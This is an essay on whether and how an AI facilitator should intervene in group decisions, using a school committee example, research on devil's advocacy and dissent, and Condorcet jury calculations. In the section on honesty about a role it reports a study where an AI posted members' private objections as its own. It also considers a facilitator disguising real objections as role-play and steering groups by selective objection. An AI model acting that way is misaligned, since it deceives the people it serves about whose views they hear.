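The right amount of pressure also depends on who is in the room. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* (2021), a post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, contrasts large companies whose lawyers may want a mediator to push both sides with a person who has no lawyer and faces an opponent who does. The same pressure can harm that person. Five volunteers listening to a fluent AI facilitator may be more like the person without a lawyer.

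### One model in thousands of meetings

A single AI model may serve thousands of groups in the same week, so it could influence far more decisions than a mediator who acted as Stulberg's philosopher-king in one negotiation at a time. This is an argument for procedural neutrality that does not apply to human facilitators.

Suppose 1,000 school committees are considering the same reading programme, and each follows its facilitator's opinion, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the facilitators are 1,000 people who judge independently, about 200 committees will go wrong, and the number will almost always fall between 160 and 240. If one model gives every committee the same opinion, there is an 80% chance that none goes wrong and a 20% chance that all do. The average is 200 either way, but when only 200 committees go wrong, the mistake may come to light because pupils at the other 800 schools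 read better. When all 1,000 choose alike, there are no schools that made the other choice to compare them with.

The argument for keeping to process is strongest for value judgements. If a model's advice slightly favours reading over music wherever it is used, schools across a country could lose their music lessons although no parliament or ministry chose that policy. The argument is weakest for plain errors of reasoning, because pointing out a missing comparison group to 1,000 committees does no harm.

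Scale can also count against neutrality. A model with a rule of silence would apply it to every committee, so if the programme is useless and the model has good evidence of this, 1,000 committees may waste their money. The model would also repeat its habits in running discussions, and these can shift decisions even when it takes no side. The example exaggerates how uniform the opinions would be, because a model's answers vary with what each group has said and groups don't always follow advice. Scale is therefore a good reason for a facilitator not to share its values and to be careful with uncertain facts, but it doesn't justify withholding everything.

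### What a neutral facilitator can still do

A facilitator can do a lot about a hasty agreement without ever giving an opinion. It can delay the vote to give members time to reconsider. Beacock and Saltz describe facilitators who use the extra time to offer critical-thinking prompts or to have people weigh the implications of an expert's claims. The facilitator can also ask each member for a reason. If all four supporters of the reading programme cite the same 20% rise, the committee learns that it has only one piece of evidence. It can also collect views privately before anyone hears the others, and invite quiet members to speak.

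These moves could matter a lot when members hold different facts. In the earlier example of options A and B, suppose a round in which everyone lists what they know raised the chance that any given fact gets mentioned from 30% to 80%. Each person's chance of hearing enough to change sides would then rise from about 35% to about 97%. Real groups may gain much less, since people can forget a fact or decide it isn't worth mentioning.

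In the school committee's case, the facilitator might write:

> Before you vote, I'd like to take ten minutes for the steps I use before every spending decision. Please each send me a short note with your main reason for or against, anything you know that the others may not, and what would change your mind. I'll post the notes together without names, so please leave out anything you don't want the group to read. Then each of you will have a minute to speak, starting with whoever has spoken least. Please also think about how you know the result you're relying on came from what you're choosing, and which people who aren't here the decision will affect.

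The message doesn't reveal what the facilitator thinks of the programme, and the facilitator could send the same words to a committee that was about to reject it. One practical test of procedural neutrality is whether the facilitator would have done the same if the group had been leaning the other way. To pass, it has to follow the routine before every comparable decision. If it asked the questions only when it had doubts, members would soon learn to read them as a sign of doubt. The routine takes ten minutes per decision, including the many that were already sound.

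The question about the result comes close to commenting on substance rather than process, because it leads directly to the missing comparison group. If the facilitator had spotted the flaw and written the question for this committee, it would be making an argument in the form of a question, but this is a standing question that it asks about every programme.

The warning about what to leave out also matters because, under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on what they learn in a private session without consent. If the quiet member told the facilitator in confidence that a nearby school had dropped the programme, a facilitator under the same rule would have to persuade her to share the fact or let the other four vote without knowing it. Removing names protects her only partly, because in a group of five the others may guess who wrote the note.

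### Whether silence favours the majority

If four of five members favour a purchase and nobody intervenes, the group will make it. Critics of neutrality infer that a facilitator who holds back has sided with the four. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Evaluation or Guidance* (2018) makes a similar complaint about mediators in small legal claims, where many people have no legal help. It asks, "Who are we serving by keeping information to ourselves?" and distinguishes neutrality as absence of bias, which everyone wants, from passivity.

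Defenders can reply that the routine in the message is far from passive and helps the minority most. The quiet member gets a turn she would not have taken, while the four supporters mostly repeat themselves. The routine therefore favours whoever would otherwise go unheard. Its defenders can accept this lack of neutrality because the routine would do the same for a lone supporter of the programme among four opponents.

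Some theorists think even this claim is too strong. Alnemr and Niemeyer's *Online Deliberation with the Neutral, Unbiased and Artificial Facilitator* examines Sophie, an artificial facilitator meant to improve online argument, and concludes that neither people nor machines can be neutral. Some professional facilitators also doubt that neutrality is possible, and the IAF's website carries a member's article called *The myth of neutrality* (2025). Neutrality can still be worth aiming at even if nobody fully achieves it, as it is for judges, but aiming at it requires noticing one's own leanings. Soliya, an organisation that runs facilitated online dialogues, tells its facilitators that AI has biases but lacks the self-awareness to work on them. It advises them to use AI for ideas but not to let it intervene directly in a session.

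The harm done by a facilitator's restraint depends on what is wrong with the conclusion. If the committee has ranked reading above music, restraint does no harm, because there is no mistake to correct. Restraint also works well when a quiet member already knows the missing fact, since a private note and a turn to speak may be all that member needs. When the reasoning is bad, the results will be mixed. The standing question helps members who see its point, but others may answer that scores went up after the programme began, and the facilitator is not allowed to explain why that isn't enough.

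The rule is harder to justify when the group's decision would harm outsiders. The members' right to decide for themselves does not obviously include a right to decide for pupils who have no vote. The facilitator can ask who is missing, but if the committee answers "the music pupils" and votes anyway, a strictly neutral facilitator can only carry on or leave.

Strict neutrality does worst when the conclusion conflicts with evidence nobody in the group has. If only the facilitator knows of a large study that found no benefit from the programme, private notes and extra turns can't bring the study out. The facilitator could ask whether anyone has looked for other research, but if the members say the trial is enough, it must let them spend the music budget on a programme it has good reason to think useless. A human facilitator working under the IAF code could then explain that she was stepping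 out of her role and tell them about the study.

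## The view that a facilitator should bring out what the group has missed

A facilitator that knows of a large study could tell the committee about it. Some people consider this part of a facilitator's ordinary work, which it can do without first stepping out of its role. They argue that people can judge only what they have heard, so a committee that votes without hearing of the study uses its authority less well. The facilitator helps the members decide by supplying the missing fact or objection without saying how it would vote, and they can still buy the reading programme.

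### Five ways to bring something out

The five methods below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much the facilitator adds of its own. The more it adds, the more its mistakes and biases can affect the result, so a cautious facilitator would start with the weakest one that could work.

The weakest method is to ask what would change the members' minds.

> Before you vote, could each of you write down one claim that would make you switch sides if it were true? I'll post the list, and we can see whether anyone here knows whether any of them are true.

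This process intervention works when somebody in the room has the missing fact. The quiet member may see "another school tried it and gave up" on the list and realise that what she knows matters. The list won't help if nobody thinks of the right question.

A facilitator can also restate an objection that the group dropped. For example, a member may have asked early on whether the children's scores would have risen anyway, and the others began talking about delivery dates instead.

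> About twenty minutes ago, one of you asked whether the scores might have gone up without the programme. I don't think anyone answered. Do you want to come back to that before you vote?

The objection belongs to the group, but the facilitator has chosen to revive this one and not the other loose ends of the meeting.

If nobody has raised the objection, the facilitator can play devil's advocate and make the case itself.

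> I'll spend two minutes arguing against the purchase. I argue against the leading option before every spending vote, so please don't read this as my opinion. Children's reading usually improves over a school year, and your trial can't show how much of the 20% came from the programme. You would be giving up music lessons for a gain you couldn't measure. A second trial, with a comparison group, would tell you more before you buy. How would you answer that?

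These arguments use only what the members already know about the trial and the budget. Supplying outside evidence goes further. Suppose the facilitator has searched and found one large study.

> I looked for research on this programme, both for and against. The largest study compared 60 schools that used it with 60 that didn't, and reading scores rose by the same amount in both groups. Those schools were bigger than yours. Two small trials reported gains, but neither had a comparison group. The links are below, so you can check whether I've described them fairly.

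Of the five methods, only this one can help when the conclusion conflicts with evidence that no member has.

The strongest method is to speak for people who are absent.

> The money would come from music lessons, and none of the pupils who take them are here. I haven't asked them, so I don't know what they want. Some might say that their families can't pay for lessons anywhere else. Would you like to hear from a few of them before you decide?

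Stulberg objected that a mediator can't speak for absent people without knowing who they are or what they would want. The facilitator partly meets this objection by presenting its guess as a guess and suggesting that the committee ask. The message still comes last on the list because what absent pupils would say is harder for members to check than a study. Raising the pupils' interests also brings the facilitator close to telling the committee what it ought to value.

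### What dissent does to human groups

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether groups think better when someone argues against them. The best-known experiments compare devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who actually hold the opposing view.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one such experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. The options ran up to "over $525,000", and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages that seemed to come from the other participants. In these messages, two people agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.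 Both kinds of dissenter used the same words.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, the opposite of what the technique is meant to do.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters because participants don't know what the advocates believe. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same prepared comments in each group. She was either a sincere dissenter or an appointed devil's advocate. In the groups with an advocate, members knew that she agreed with her script, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know her view. Participants who met the sincere dissenter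 thought of more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who met any of the three advocates, including the one known to be arguing her real opinion.

These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a script, so they don't show whether a group would have decided better. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied live three-person groups formed from 201 employees and managers. In some groups, everyone favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this.

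In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues then measured the decisions themselves by asking 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. A hidden profile was present for 116 of the groups.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
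| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and someone favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A group was therefore more likely to find the right answer if its members disagreed, even when all of them were wrong at first. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it, but their method of creating disagreement worked poorly.

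A facilitator can uncover sincere disagreement among members but can't create it, so it has reason to ask questions and return to dropped objections before introducing a devil's advocate.

Management researchers have reported better results for devil's advocacy. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had groups of middle managers work on strategic plans by seeking consensus, using a devil's advocate, or using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Both methods with built-in conflict led to better decisions than consensus did, and neither did better than the other. Members of those groups re-examined their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept the group's decision. All three methods worked better and faster with practice.

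Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than their average member did alone. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better recommendations than groups using dialectical inquiry, whether they met in person or by computer.

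Devil's advocacy has also helped with a hidden profile. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave groups a murder mystery in which each member held a vital clue. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal friction. The researchers warn that this friction could make a decision harder to carry out, and they suspect the benefit would shrink if the clues were harder to piece together.

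The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Nemeth compared the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, while the management researchers compared it with groups that had no organised dissent. A devil's advocate could easily be worse than a sincere dissenter and better than none. Nemeth's advocates also argued for a fixed position from a script, whereas those in the murder mystery were told to question assumptions, probe the group's thinking and encourage people to think differently, according to Roberto (2012), so they were closer to a facilitator asking good questions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that techniques like devil's advocacy give a discussion more structure, which may account for some of the improvement.

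One experiment suggests that real and assigned dissent work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008), groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. They were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. An AI facilitator might therefore do more good by strengthening a quiet member's doubts than by arguing with a group whose members all agree.

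### Would an AI have the same problem?

Nemeth thinks role-play fails because it shows no courage or conviction. People who face a sincere and persistent opponent have to consider that they may be wrong, but they engage differently with an actor because they can't tell what she believes and have no hope of changing her mind. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes the nearest substitute for sincere dissent she knows. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and its author has to defend it under questioning.

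An AI avoids some of a human advocate's difficulties. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue weakly for what they don't believe, and that their colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. A language model can write a strong case for either side and doesn't risk losing friends on the committee. But these advantages would not close the gap Nemeth found between sincere and appointed dissenters, because both made identical arguments.

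Her explanation may count even more heavily against an AI. A program needs no courage to disagree with a committee, and members may assume that its developer told it to object. They could then treat even its well-founded objections as role-play. Nemeth's second experiment makes this a serious possibility, since the experimenter's request was enough to spoil the effect of a sincere opinion. However, her participants believed they were dealing with people, and they might have reacted differently to software.

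This matters little when the facilitator supplies a fact. If a study found that 60 schools gained nothing from the programme, the committee can read it without wondering what the facilitator believes. So when there is relevant evidence, a facilitator should usually present it rather than play devil's advocate.

### Choosing what to raise

A facilitator can push a group in one direction while saying only true things. Suppose 1,000 committees are deciding whether to buy the programme, half lean towards buying it and half against, and an objection from the facilitator makes one committee in five change sides. If the facilitator objects only when a committee leans towards buying, the number that buy falls from 500 to 400. If it objects to whichever option each committee favours, 100 committees switch in each direction and 500 still buy.

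Defenders of this view therefore propose rules for when to object that apply equally to any conclusion the group might favor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had an AI post a counterargument after about every eight messages, whichever way the group was leaning. Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that didn't know the right answer, so it couldn't object only when the group favored the wrong one.

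Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, applied a similar rule to the content of the objections. They asked 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and listed the arguments in their answers. During ten-minute group discussions of the topic, their bot checked at two, five and eight minutes which arguments nobody had mentioned, picked one at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

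In the larger of two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot used an average of 15.4 different arguments. Groups used 17.4 when the bot was labeled a moderator and 16.6 when it was labeled an AI moderator, but the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who had the bot, under either label, rated the discussion as less representative of people's views than participants without it did. The experiments didn't test whether anyone reached a better conclusion, and Alsobay and colleagues found that groups can share more information without making better decisions.

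Random selection keeps the bot from favouring a side, but people still chose the experts and decided what counted as a separate argument. Random selection can also bring up a minor point while a serious one goes unmentioned. A school committee needs to hear about the missing comparison group before it hears that the workbooks are heavy, and putting them in that order requires a judgement about importance. The facilitator can at least make its judgement visible by citing its sources and saying what else it found, as in the message about the 60 schools. Five volunteers at the end of an evening may not open the links, but one of them could, or a parent could later.

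### When balance misleads

Treating both sides equally also causes trouble when the evidence is one-sided. If nine good studies had found that the programme works and one had found that it doesn't, a facilitator that gave each side two minutes would make a settled question look open. Critics of journalism call this false balance. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026) finds it in coverage of a September 2025 announcement in which the American president warned against taking the painkiller during pregnancy. Reporters presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

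Telling people how many experts hold each view does not fully solve the problem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many film critics had liked or disliked a film, or how many economists had agreed or disagreed with a claim. Some participants also read one comment from each side, along with an explanation of how Koehler had picked the comments. Those participants were worse at telling strong consensus from weak. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide policy, even on questions where nearly all of them agreed. A facilitator that mentions the nine studies and then argues vividly for the tenth could likewise leave the committee with the wrong impression of how much the studies agree.

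A warning may work better. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which a total of 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Having five supporters of the science and one denier on the panel, instead of three of each, did not reduce the harm the denier did to viewers' attitudes, but explaining false balance to viewers beforehand did. The researchers caution that this may hold only for highly educated people such as the students they tested. Before playing devil's advocate, a facilitator could give a similar warning that two minutes of argument against the programme doesn't mean that half the evidence is against it.

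A model's instructions could also create false balance. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests a prompt for models that answer questions from documents they have looked up. The prompt tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally and to report disagreement where a question is genuinely contested. A facilitator would do well if it took this to mean examining both sides equally closely, but it would go wrong on the ten studies if it gave both sides equal weight.

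Pressure from group members could be another cause, though the evidence is weaker. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small language models with simulated users who expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the models shifted to false balance in a single exchange. One defended climate science more firmly but rebutted vaccine myths less firmly. All three are far weaker than current models, and none was tested with a group.

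*A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who recommended "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". For a facilitator, that means searching equally hard for evidence on both sides, judging it by the same standards, and reporting which side has more. The report will often be lopsided, and should be. But a facilitator that tells the committee that nearly all the good evidence is against the programme comes very close to saying that the committee is wrong.

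### Honesty about a role

An AI that argues for something it doesn't believe has to say so, or it deceives the group about its own view. Members who later found out would have reason to doubt its summaries as well. The warning at the start of the devil's advocate message prevents this, because members who read it won't mistake the argument for the AI's own view. A system can also mislead people about whose view they are hearing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an AI posted members' private objections as its own.

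A facilitator that has said it is playing devil's advocate may argue one side, but it may not invent a study or exaggerate what a real one found. It also shouldn't leave an objection unanswered if it knows the answer. Suppose it has argued that the scores would have risen without the programme, although it knows of a good trial in which pupils on the programme improved more than a comparison group. If no member mentions that trial, the facilitator should do so when it drops the role. Otherwise it will have misled the committee, even though everything it said was true.

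If Nemeth is right, labeling an argument as devil's advocacy makes it less effective. The facilitator should still use the label, because members have agreed to a facilitator that helps them think, not to one that pretends to hold opinions to provoke them. A better response to her findings than dropping the label is to save devil's advocacy for meetings where nobody has a real objection to revive and there is no outside evidence to supply.

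The label can also mislead in the opposite direction. A facilitator that thinks the purchase is a mistake could present its real objections as a routine exercise, and the committee would never learn that it meant them. Arguing against the leading option before every vote makes the label more accurate, because the facilitator would have objected whatever it thought. But a member may still ask, "Do you actually believe that?" If the facilitator wants to keep its verdict private, it should say that it is declining to answer rather than claim to have no view.

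## The view that a facilitator should say when it disagrees

A fourth view is that a facilitator that seriously doubts the group's conclusion should say so before the vote, give its reasons, and leave the decision to the members. None of the earlier views requires a facilitator to tell the group what it thinks. This approach, disclosed disagreement, differs from devil's advocacy because the facilitator believes the objections it raises. It also goes further than supplying a study, because the facilitator says what it thinks the study implies for the decision.

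### Why a facilitator might owe the group its opinion

A facilitator's opinion can affect its work even if it never states that opinion. Suppose it thinks the reading programme is a waste of money. It still has to summarise the discussion and choose which unresolved points to return to, and it may spend one line of the summary on the 20% rise and a whole paragraph on the missing comparison group. Members who don't know its opinion have little reason to look for bias. If it tells them, they can argue with its reasons, and one of them can check the summary.

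The other argument is that silence can mislead. A facilitator that has already corrected a date and queried a sum will seem to have checked everything, so the committee may take its silence about the trial as a sign that the trial is sound. If the members learn after the music budget is gone that the facilitator thought the trial proved almost nothing, they will want to know why it didn't tell them, and "That wasn't my role" will be a weak answer.

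Neither argument applies to every doubt. A facilitator that announced each small reservation would make the important ones hard to notice. Disclosing disagreement also gives members a reason to check a slanted summary, but doesn't correct the slant. And members learn the facilitator's real opinion only if the model can report it accurately and doesn't drop it as soon as the group pushes back.

### Kelly's four stances

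Teachers face a similar choice when a class discusses a controversial issue. In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), the education scholar Thomas Kelly described four stances a teacher could take and judged committed impartiality the most defensible. The definitions below follow Dhillon's summary in *The case against impartial university teaching*, and the last column applies them to the school committee.

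| Stance | What the teacher does | What an AI facilitator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | Avoids controversial issues | Declines to run a discussion about cutting music |
| Exclusive partiality | Promotes one side | Tries to talk the committee out of the purchase |
| Neutral impartiality | Has pupils explore the issue and takes no side | Collects reasons, shares out the turns and keeps quiet about the trial |
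| Committed impartiality | Takes a side openly and encourages debate | Says the trial proves little, then makes sure the programme's supporters can answer |

Committed impartiality is coherent as long as impartiality doesn't mean having no opinion. EdCan's *Impartiality Without Illusions*, an essay by the education professor Bruce Maxwell, treats neutrality as a personal stance and impartiality as a way of running a lesson. A teacher can reveal her views and still run a fair discussion. Keeping quiet about them doesn't guarantee fairness, because she can still steer the class through what she emphasises.

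The best evidence for this view comes from American classrooms during presidential elections. *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure* (Journell, 2016) describes a teacher who tried to appear neutral in 2012 but regularly showed in lessons that he preferred Barack Obama's policies. After the election, Journell asked the teacher's 26 pupils how he had voted. Eleven answered correctly based on things he had said, eight guessed correctly without such evidence, four thought he had voted for Mitt Romney, and three had no idea. Journell argues that pupils who can't detect a teacher's leaning may mistake his opinions for facts. In 2008, Journell had studied two teachers who told their classes how they would vote, and surveys before and after showed no shift towards either teacher's politics.

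This evidence is suggestive but limited. The 2012 survey shows that most pupils couldn't trace the teacher's preference to his lessons, but it doesn't show that the preference influenced them. The 2008 result comes from only two classes, and pupils in the middle of a presidential campaign may already have had firm loyalties. A committee member who had never heard of a comparison group before this evening might be much easier to persuade.

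Critics of disclosure worry about the teacher's power. The literary scholar Stanley Fish, whom Journell quotes, thought pupils might change their behaviour without noticing once they knew where a teacher stood. Maxwell reports teachers' fears that pupils may adopt a teacher's view to win approval or better marks, and that a teacher's visible conviction can silence those who disagree. According to *the paradox of partisanship*, public servants have a duty to represent a diverse public. Journell admits that the line between committed impartiality and exclusive partiality is thin and that teachers move back and forth across it.

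Many teachers have remained unconvinced by Kelly. Miller-Lane, Denton and May interviewed twelve secondary school teachers in a rural American county for *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006). Most rejected disclosing their own views, and nine feared a backlash from the community. They preferred to be open about broad values such as tolerance and justice.

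Some of these objections are weaker for an AI facilitator. It gives no marks, and the adults on a committee can overrule it. It has no job to lose, though the company that sells it may worry about a backlash. But it can still silence people. If it controls the speaking order and then announces that the supporters have misread their evidence, a hesitant supporter may decide not to speak. The line Journell describes may also be easier for software to cross, because it can keep producing fluent rebuttals to every reply. The facilitator moves from disclosing an opinion to campaigning if it rebuts all five members in turn instead of stating its doubt once and answering questions about it.

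### What the facilitator might tell the committee

A message to the school committee could look like this.

> Before you vote, I should tell you that I disagree with part of your reasoning. I don't think the trial shows that the programme works, because without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the 20% rise would have happened anyway. I'm confident about that, but much less sure whether the programme works, since a weak trial doesn't show that it fails. I'm not taking a side on whether better reading would be worth losing music lessons. I'd like to hear from anyone who thinks I've misunderstood how the trial was run, or who thinks it's good enough to act on. I'll help you carry out whatever you decide.

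The message separates the weakness of the trial from the question of whether the programme works. A blunter message, such as "I don't think you should buy this", would conflate the two and add an unstated judgement about music.

The message also gives members an argument they can check. Maxwell quotes a Canadian Supreme Court ruling that "the information, not the personal views of the teacher" should guide a classroom discussion. A member who knows that a second school served as a comparison can answer the facilitator's argument in one sentence. If the facilitator gave only its verdict, she would have to guess what was wrong with it.

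A facilitator that refuses to take a side on music may seem inconsistent, since a hidden preference for music could shape its summary as much as any other hidden opinion. But the scale argument for procedural neutrality counts against a model volunteering its preference to thousands of committees. One compromise is that the facilitator doesn't volunteer a preference, but if a member asks whether it has one, it answers honestly and adds that its preference is no reason to change theirs.

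### When the AI is likelier to be right

An open objection helps most when the facilitator is right, and a group of people who all disagree with it is some evidence that it isn't. The Condorcet jury theorem, the result behind the earlier example of five independent voters, gives a way to weigh the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number *n* of people vote on it. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

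P = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, adding up the terms from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which *h* people are right. If *p* is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of voters who are right only 51% of the time. A majority of 250 of them is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98%.

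The committee has only five members. Suppose that the question is whether the programme raises reading scores more than ordinary lessons do, and that yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each member is right 60% of the time on questions like this, and the AI is right 80% of the time. All five members say yes, and the AI says no.

A member is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to say "yes" if the programme works as if it doesn't. If the five judged independently, their votes together favour "yes" by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The AI's vote favours "no" by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The probability that the AI is right is therefore 4/(4 + 7.6), or about 0.35, even though it is much more accurate than any single member.

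Now suppose that the first member formed a view and the other four followed it. Their five votes contain only one judgement, which favours yes by 1.5 to 1. The AI is then right with probability 4/(4 + 1.5), or about 0.73. The group would need four independent judgements in favour of yes to be more likely right than the AI, because 1.5³ is about 3.4, which is less than the AI's odds of 4, and 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

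The committee's actual discussion looks more like the second case, since the supporters all rely on the same 20% rise. A facilitator that has worked with a group for months can also look at the group's voting record. Five independent members who are each right 60% of the time would vote unanimously on only about 9% of questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses the term "dissent deficit" for a shortage of disagreement compared with what independent voting would produce. The paper warns that easy questions and differences in ability can also make splits rarer, so a facilitator would have to allow for those before concluding that members follow one another.

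Even a 35% chance that the group is wrong may justify speaking, because hearing the objection takes a few minutes and a mistaken purchase could leave the school without music lessons. But at 35%, about two out of three objections would be false alarms, so the facilitator should phrase its objection as a question the group may well be able to answer. If the chance is 73%, it can reasonably ask the members to postpone the vote.

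These figures depend on several assumptions besides the equal starting odds. The AI and each member must be as good at recognising programmes that work as programmes that don't, and the AI's mistakes must be unrelated to the members'. If all six have relied on the same misleading brochure, the calculation doesn't apply. The accuracy figures must also hold for this question. An AI that is right about 80% of questions in general may do much worse on a small programme with little research behind it.

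### What it costs when members copy the AI

If the AI gives its opinion before members have settled on theirs, some may copy it. Suppose each member independently has a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer and otherwise uses their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time.

When the AI is right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the jury formula gives a correct majority 94.2% of the time. When the AI is wrong, a member is right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the majority is right 16.3% of the time. For an AI with accuracy *a*, the majority is therefore right with probability 0.942a + 0.163(1 − a).

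| How the members decide | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 60% | 68.3% |
| Copying an 80% AI half the time | 70% | 78.6% |
| Copying a 65% AI half the time | 62.5% | 66.9% |

In the last row, copying an AI that is right 65% of the time makes every member more accurate but the committee less accurate. The members now tend to be wrong together, and a majority vote can't correct errors that most voters share. The AI has to be right more than about 66.7% of the time for copying it to improve the committee's accuracy. Even with the 80% AI, shared errors take away about a third of the possible gain, since five independent members who were each right 70% of the time would reach the 84% of the earlier example.

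Influence isn't always harmful in this way. Estlund shows that people can follow an opinion leader and still satisfy the theorem's independence condition. Independence fails if one voter's being right makes another more likely to be right, and a shared influence need not do that. In his example, the leader doesn't vote, much like a facilitator, and is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time and each agree with the leader 60% of the time. The example's probabilities are set so that both voters are right together 36% of the time, which is exactly the 0.6 × 0.6 that independence requires.

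Estlund's voters agree with their leader more often when the leader is right (62.5% of the time) than when the leader is wrong (50%). He contrasts them with someone who follows a newspaper's advice seven times out of ten and believes she knows when to reject it, but chooses her three exceptions no better than at random. He calls this blind partial deference and shows that it breaks independence when the leader is fallible. As a rough test, he asks whether voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. The committee members who copy the AI that is right 80% of the time fail this test, because they are right 70% of the time and agree with the AI 78% of the time.

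This gives the facilitator another reason to explain its disagreement. Members who know why it doubts the trial have some chance of noticing when it is mistaken, as Estlund's voters do, but if they hear only its verdict, they can do little except adopt or ignore it.

The order in which people give their opinions matters too. Suppose the members write down their answers before hearing from the AI, and someone then weights each of the six judgements by its odds of being right. An AI that is right 80% of the time counts for about 3.4 members, so its answer stands unless all five oppose it, and the combined answer is right 80.7% of the time. An AI that is right 65% of the time counts for about 1.5 members and only decides votes that split three to two, but the combined answer is right 71.1% of the time. The same AI that harmed the committee when members copied it helps when they answer first.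 *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that accuracy improves when people and AI judge independently and their answers are then combined. A school committee won't do this arithmetic, and the AI has no vote, but members who have written down their own answers can at least see whether they are changing them for a reason.

### Does the AI know how often it is right?

These calculations all assume that the AI's accuracy is known. In a meeting, the facilitator has to estimate its own accuracy. Its estimates are well calibrated if the claims it calls 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, cites research showing that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outputs, can make this worse.

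Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. The estimates were still informative, since a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

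Research mathematics is very different from a reading trial, and models do better on more ordinary questions. On the multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two leading models were better calibrated than the human tester, although newer models were not always better than older ones. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and developers would have to test each new version of a facilitator on the kinds of question it will meet.

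Overconfidence would change the advice above. Suppose the AI believes it is right 80% of the time but is right only 65% of the time. Its chance of being right against five independent members falls from 0.35 to 0.20. Against one member and four followers, it falls from 0.73 to 0.55, which is a weak reason to postpone a vote. Khaitan and colleagues' result suggests a partial remedy. A model whose percentages are wrong may still rank its doubts correctly, so it could raise the strongest ones and leave out the numbers.

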